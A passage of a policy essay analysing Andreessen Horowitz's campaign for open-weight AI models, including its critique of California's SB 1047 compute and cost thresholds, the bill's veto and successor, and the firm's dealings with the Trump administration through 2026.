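Many people who defended open models alongside a16z accepted more regulation than the firm did. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it published a statement of support (Meta, 2023) whose signers included Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and several academics. Its title endorses Meta's "Open Approach to Today's AI", which does not commit anyone to publishing future models. That September, Zuckerberg (2023) told senators in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* that Congress should engage with AI to support both innovation and safeguards, and that Meta did not open-source everything.

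Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from October 2023, gives two of the same reasons for openness as a16z, that it enables independent research and lowers barriers for new companies. But Mozilla also wanted openness to help regulators "adopt tools to monitor large scale AI systems". Casado saw public scrutiny as a reason to need less regulation, while Mozilla thought it could make regulation work better.

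The AI researcher Andrew Ng took a position closer to the firm's. In *Keep Open Source Free*, Ng (2023) urged governments not to pass rules that would stifle open-source development and to distinguish between regulating a technology and regulating its uses. A hospital would then have to show that its diagnostic software was safe, whichever model it was built on. This approach is sensible for hospitals, but it doesn't help with a criminal who downloads a model and never applies for approval.

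Politicians were somewhat sympathetic to these arguments. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took evidence on open and closed models from Mozilla.ai and from Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, closed the session at which Casado had appeared by agreeing that competition among open-source developers could help with safety and security if the leading developers took a more modular approach (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*).

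Microsoft, which had proposed licensing in 2023, had joined the alliance by July 2026, according to Techmeme's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, a16z, and others sign a letter defending open-source AI*, a summary of reporting by The Information. Signing the letter doesn't strictly contradict Microsoft's 2023 plan, which did not cover smaller models, but the company's emphasis had changed. Microsoft rents out computers on which customers run open models, and Nvidia sells the chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to say that open models strengthen cybersecurity.

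Huang's point was timely because Anthropic had decided that spring to withhold Mythos. Defenders with an open model can search their own systems without sending private code to another company. Attackers can search too, and they need only one unfixed flaw. Much therefore depends on how long defenders have a new capability to themselves before it appears in a model anyone can download.

### China

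Andreessen told the Senate that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it. Casado warned, "Overbearing regulations risk ceding our leadership to China," and listed cybersecurity, intelligence and warfare among the areas where America could fall behind. The firm gave the House of Lords nearly the same text with the countries changed, making Britain the "technological beacon".

The obvious difficulty is that China can download open models too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence. Meta's license prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce it in China. Meta replied that one outdated model hardly mattered given how much of its own money China was investing.

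Andreessen's answer was that closed models weren't safe from China either. In March 2024 he called American AI labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and said the government must therefore nationalize OpenAI immediately (Fortune, 2024). He was arguing with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, and the proposal reads as mockery of people who compared AI to the atomic bomb but left it in the hands of a startup. He had a point about security, but a lab can fix poor security, and a thief still has to get past whatever security there is. If the weights are published, China can get them without stealing them.

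By December 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese. They were still some months behind the best closed ones, which were American.

a16z had seen this coming and took it as a reason for America to publish more. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" and praised its openness as a gift to the world. Later that year Casado said that among the startups pitching to the firm that used open models, about 80% were using Chinese ones. The firm's filing that December asked Washington to put startups first in order to keep the country's lead in science and technology.

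Critics of open release draw the opposite lesson, that American companies helped their competitors get started for free. This is partly true of the early years, when developers around the world learned from Llama and built on it. It explains much less about 2026, because Chinese companies had by then been training their own large models from scratch for years, and because a developer can also learn from a closed model by training on its answers.

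a16z's prediction has not come true in the form the firm gave it. China took the lead in open models while no American law required a license to publish one, and American companies kept the lead in closed models. Regulation can't explain the first of these, since the companies with the strongest American models chose for themselves not to publish them.

A narrower version of the argument has grown stronger. If Congress required approval for any model as capable as the best ones on sale in December 2026, the rule would not yet affect any open model. But if Chinese developers kept up their pace, one of them would soon publish a model that good. Anyone could then download it, while an American company would still need permission to publish its own.

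## Startups, California's SB 1047 and party politics

On 5 July 2024 a16z's founders published *The Little Tech Agenda*, a short manifesto that called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, or "Little Tech" (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They complained that regulators had used investigations and threats against blockchain companies and were starting to do the same to AI. They also accused officials of pressing banks to drop disfavored startups, favoring established suppliers in defense contracts, and stopping large companies from buying startups. They warned that a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, meaning increases in the value of things the owner hasn't sold, would "absolutely kill" startups and the venture capital industry.

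The founders asked for looser rules in health care, education and housing, along with more nuclear power, more skilled immigration, defense work for new companies and help for American technology firms abroad. They wrote one sentence about AI regulation and did not mention open source.

Some of this agenda would help investors at least as much as startups. Andreessen and Horowitz accused incumbents of trying to stifle startups, but also wanted incumbents to be free to buy them. A sale rewards the founders and their backers, which encourages people to start companies, but it also removes a competitor. A critique in Tech Policy Press mocked the agenda on this point and called it self-serving.

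### What SB 1047 required

a16z already had a specific bill to fight. SB 1047 had passed the California Senate 32–1 in May, as Fortune (2024) reported, and was now before the Assembly.

After amendments on 3 July, the bill covered any new model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the law firm Foley (2024). It also covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

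Before training such a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it had to test whether the model could help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also had to hire an outside auditor and certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could seek a penalty of 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and ask a court to order the model shut down or deleted. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee these rules but not issue licenses.

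Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, wrote in an open letter on 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy.

### Did the bill cover startups?

Ramaswamy wrote that training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million even for early-stage AI startups. He based this on the fact that many of them, including several a16z had funded, had raised well over that amount. But the bill counted the cost of training a single model. A startup that raised $150 million and spent $100 million of it on computing could train ten models at $10 million each, and the bill would cover none of them.

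He also counted three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, from Google, Meta and probably OpenAI. The bill applied that threshold to fine-tuning a model it already covered, but those companies had trained their models from scratch. None came near the 10^26 threshold for new models. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is below even the lower threshold.

The firm's general objection to compute thresholds is more serious. Computers get faster and training runs get bigger, so a number that singles out the most powerful models today may soon catch ordinary ones. Ramaswamy's example was the American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, whose limits a modern iPhone would exceed. (Officials did raise those limits several times as computers improved.)

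The effect on SB 1047 depends on what the operations cost. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which is reasonable for 2024, then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. The fine-tuning limit of 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $42 million.

Ramaswamy cited an estimate that the amount of computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer using 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the main limit, would pass the limit in a little over three years. If the rule had depended only on the number of operations, as in Biden's executive order, a16z would have been right that it would come to cover far more than the first few companies.

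But SB 1047 also had the $100 million test, and as computing gets cheaper, fewer training runs of a given size cost that much. Ramaswamy invoked Moore's law, roughly that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years at little extra cost. If the cost of an operation halves every two years, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $69 million after two years, and the bill no longer covers it. A startup would have to spend more than $100 million on one model to be covered, however many operations it used. A startup that began at $5 million and kept up with the 4.1-fold annual growth in operations would reach $100 million in just under three years, since its training costs would nearly triple each year. Some of a16z's companies might have spent that much, but few startups can.

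The objection was strongest against the fine-tuning rule, which had no minimum cost in July. On the same assumption about prices, the cost of reaching that limit would fall from $42 million to about $10 million in four years and $5 million in six. A fairly small company could then come under the bill for adapting someone else's model. Ramaswamy also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. That was wrong, because the duties fell on developers, and a company that modified a model counted as a developer only if it did a very large amount of fine-tuning.

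### Did founders face criminal charges?

Y Combinator had warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this a scare tactic, because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath. a16z had said more carefully that the bill would impose criminal liability "in some cases". This was literally true of a founder who lied to the state about a covered model their company had trained.

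In the August letter, Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was generally correct about perjury but still argued that an executive might face charges for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". In California an honest omission isn't perjury, because the person must know that the statement is false. He was more convincing when he argued that lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable risk, and that the state would learn little from the list.

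The July text of SB 1047 allowed penalties for violations that had not yet hurt anyone, so Wiener was wrong to write that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

### Were open models at a disadvantage?

In the letter's most specific complaint about openness, Ramaswamy read the shutdown rule as requiring developers to be able to switch off even copies that strangers had downloaded. Wiener said the rule applied only to models in the developer's control. The bill's text supports Wiener's reading, because it classed even unmodified copies as "derivatives" and required developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled.

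The bill did put open models at a disadvantage, though. It required developers to give "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that published its weights could not cite its monitoring of users, so it would have to show that the model was safe even after someone had removed its safeguards. The bill did not ban open release, but it made this harder to defend in court for models above the threshold.

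Ramaswamy hardly discussed this. He focused on a proposed advisory committee on open source, and feared that courts would treat the committee's guidelines as a standard for reasonable behavior.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August, and the changes met several of a16z's objections. Calvin summarized the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

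| a16z's objection | August amendment |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning had no minimum cost | Exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on it, with no agency able to change the figure |
| Executives had to certify under penalty of perjury | Dropped the perjury penalty, leaving existing law on false documents |
| The attorney general had sweeping remedies | Limited penalties to actual harm or imminent risk, and no longer named shutdown or deletion |
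| "Reasonable assurance" was vague | Substituted "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard |
| A new agency could change the compute threshold | Abolished the agency but gave the power to an existing one |
| Open models were at a disadvantage | Clarified that a developer was liable only for harm its model caused or materially enabled |
| The law should punish misuse and leave development alone | No change |

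The last objection was the only one a16z could not negotiate, because Wiener's bill was meant to prevent attacks before existing law could punish anyone for them.

### Opponents, supporters and the veto

Opposition to the bill extended well beyond a few investors. Y Combinator organized more than 140 startups against it, according to the newsletter From the New World, which also opposed it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener in August. She thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical catastrophes and too little on harms that AI was already causing. A later letter from Democrats on the committee lists eight California members of Congress who had written to Newsom.

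Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, endorsed the bill. Anthropic concluded after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it too, although his company xAI, which a16z had invested in, would have had to comply.

The August letter cited "widespread concerns from nearly every major developer and investor", and OpenAI, Google and Meta did all object. Their opposition is awkward for a16z because the same letter warned that the bill would handicap startups "to the benefit of big tech", and it is odd that most of big tech would try to stop a bill that helped it.

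The best defense of Andreessen's theory of regulatory capture is that incumbents want rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. A federal license might do that. SB 1047 exempted small developers and exposed large ones to lawsuits, so a selfish incumbent would have opposed it. On this reading the theory survives, but SB 1047 was a poor example of it. An incumbent might also oppose a somewhat useful state law in the hope of getting a better federal one, and OpenAI did say that it wanted Congress to act instead. But if both support and opposition count as evidence of capture, no one can use the theory to work out which bills to worry about.

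Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored whether people used them in risky settings. He said it would impose strict standards on basic uses of a large model while missing small, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public a false sense of security. a16z agreed with him about regulating uses, but a law that addressed his concern about small models would reach more startups.

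Newsom also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He set up an expert group, and in September 2025 he signed a successor bill, SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented it as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold that protects startups much more directly than one based on the number of computing operations used in training.

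### Trump, Microsoft and the disputed meetings

In the Little Tech Agenda, the founders promised to support or oppose politicians regardless of party. Eleven days later they endorsed Donald Trump on the firm's podcast. According to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024), they gave taxes, AI and cryptocurrency as their reasons, and Andreessen called the proposed tax on unrealized gains "the final straw". AI policy was therefore one reason for the endorsement but, by Andreessen's account, not the deciding one.

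Andreessen and Horowitz liked Trump's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Horowitz said on their podcast that governments should regulate "when things start happening that do need regulation", and compared acting earlier to banning cars because someone might build an uncontrollable one. In October, Horowitz told employees that he would also donate to the campaign of his old friend Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent.

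On 1 November, Andreessen and Horowitz published "AI for Startups" with Brad Smith and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The four defended open source and wanted new regulation to target misuse, and only where its benefits exceeded its costs, including the costs to startups. They did not repeat Smith's 2023 proposal for licenses, so the statement was a success for a16z. It also makes the firm's division between Little Tech and Big Tech look less clear, since the two could now sign a joint statement on AI regulation.

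In December, after the election, Andreessen gave a more dramatic account of why he had turned against Biden. He told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had told him in meetings that spring not to fund AI startups, because the government would control AI through two or three large companies and protect them from competition. If his account is accurate, it is better evidence of a planned cartel than anything in his 2023 essay.

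Andreessen's account is hard to check because no recording is public and he did not say who had made the remarks. Horowitz gave a milder version on the July podcast, which *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes at length. He named several officials they had met, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. He complained that the White House thought it knew "that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies could field big models. An official may expect a market to have only a few winners without planning to choose them. Two weeks after the podcast, Raimondo's department advised against restricting open weights, which is hard to reconcile with such a plan.

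Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the founders mainly wanted access. They complained at length that Biden and the financial regulator Gary Gensler would not meet them, and spoke warmly of a three-hour dinner with Trump. His reading is hostile, but the founders themselves brought up the refused meetings.

### a16z and the Trump administration

In 2025, the new administration gave the firm much of what it wanted. Trump revoked Biden's order, and Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, became a White House adviser on AI. Andreessen Horowitz submitted recommendations for the administration's AI Action Plan, urging the government to help Little Tech compete, and the plan published that July encouraged developers to release open models. Broadband Breakfast's *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0* counted more than a dozen policymakers and commentators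 echoing the founders' agenda.

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and had OpenAI limit the release of another. In *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Trump's venture capital supporters of cheering for exactly what they had feared from Biden. Two weeks later he reported only "crickets" from Andreessen and Horowitz. The comparison is damaging because Biden's order had only required companies to report on their models.

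Horowitz's remark from 2024 offers a possible defense. The controls on Anthropic followed a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, so the government could say that something had started happening. The defense is weaker for OpenAI, because officials held back its model before the public had used it.

The firm took a public position once open models were at risk. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) had warned in June that the new controls might spread to open models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), by 20 July the administration was considering ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, including procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings. Many of the startups a16z funds or hears pitches from build on those models.

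Four days later a16z was one of the 25 original signers of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the industry letter defending open models. OpenAI and Google joined within days, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signers. Masnick (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic was the notable exception.

The signers conceded more than a16z had in 2023. They wrote that open weights carried "real and distinct risks" and that a developer could not control them after release. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions", whereas Andreessen had once wanted no barriers. Some readers doubted their motives, and Tom's Hardware noted that every model developer among the original signers already published weights. But Replit, a coding company that signed, depends on a choice of models. Its president told Fortune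 (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent.

At the end of September the White House announced an accord with the leading AI companies based on voluntary commitments. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies over regulating them. This approach was closer to what a16z had endorsed in 2024, though officials kept the powers they had used in June. By mid-October the government had not banned Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a narrower approach that included procurement bans. A startup could still build its product on a Chinese model but might then have trouble selling that product to the government.
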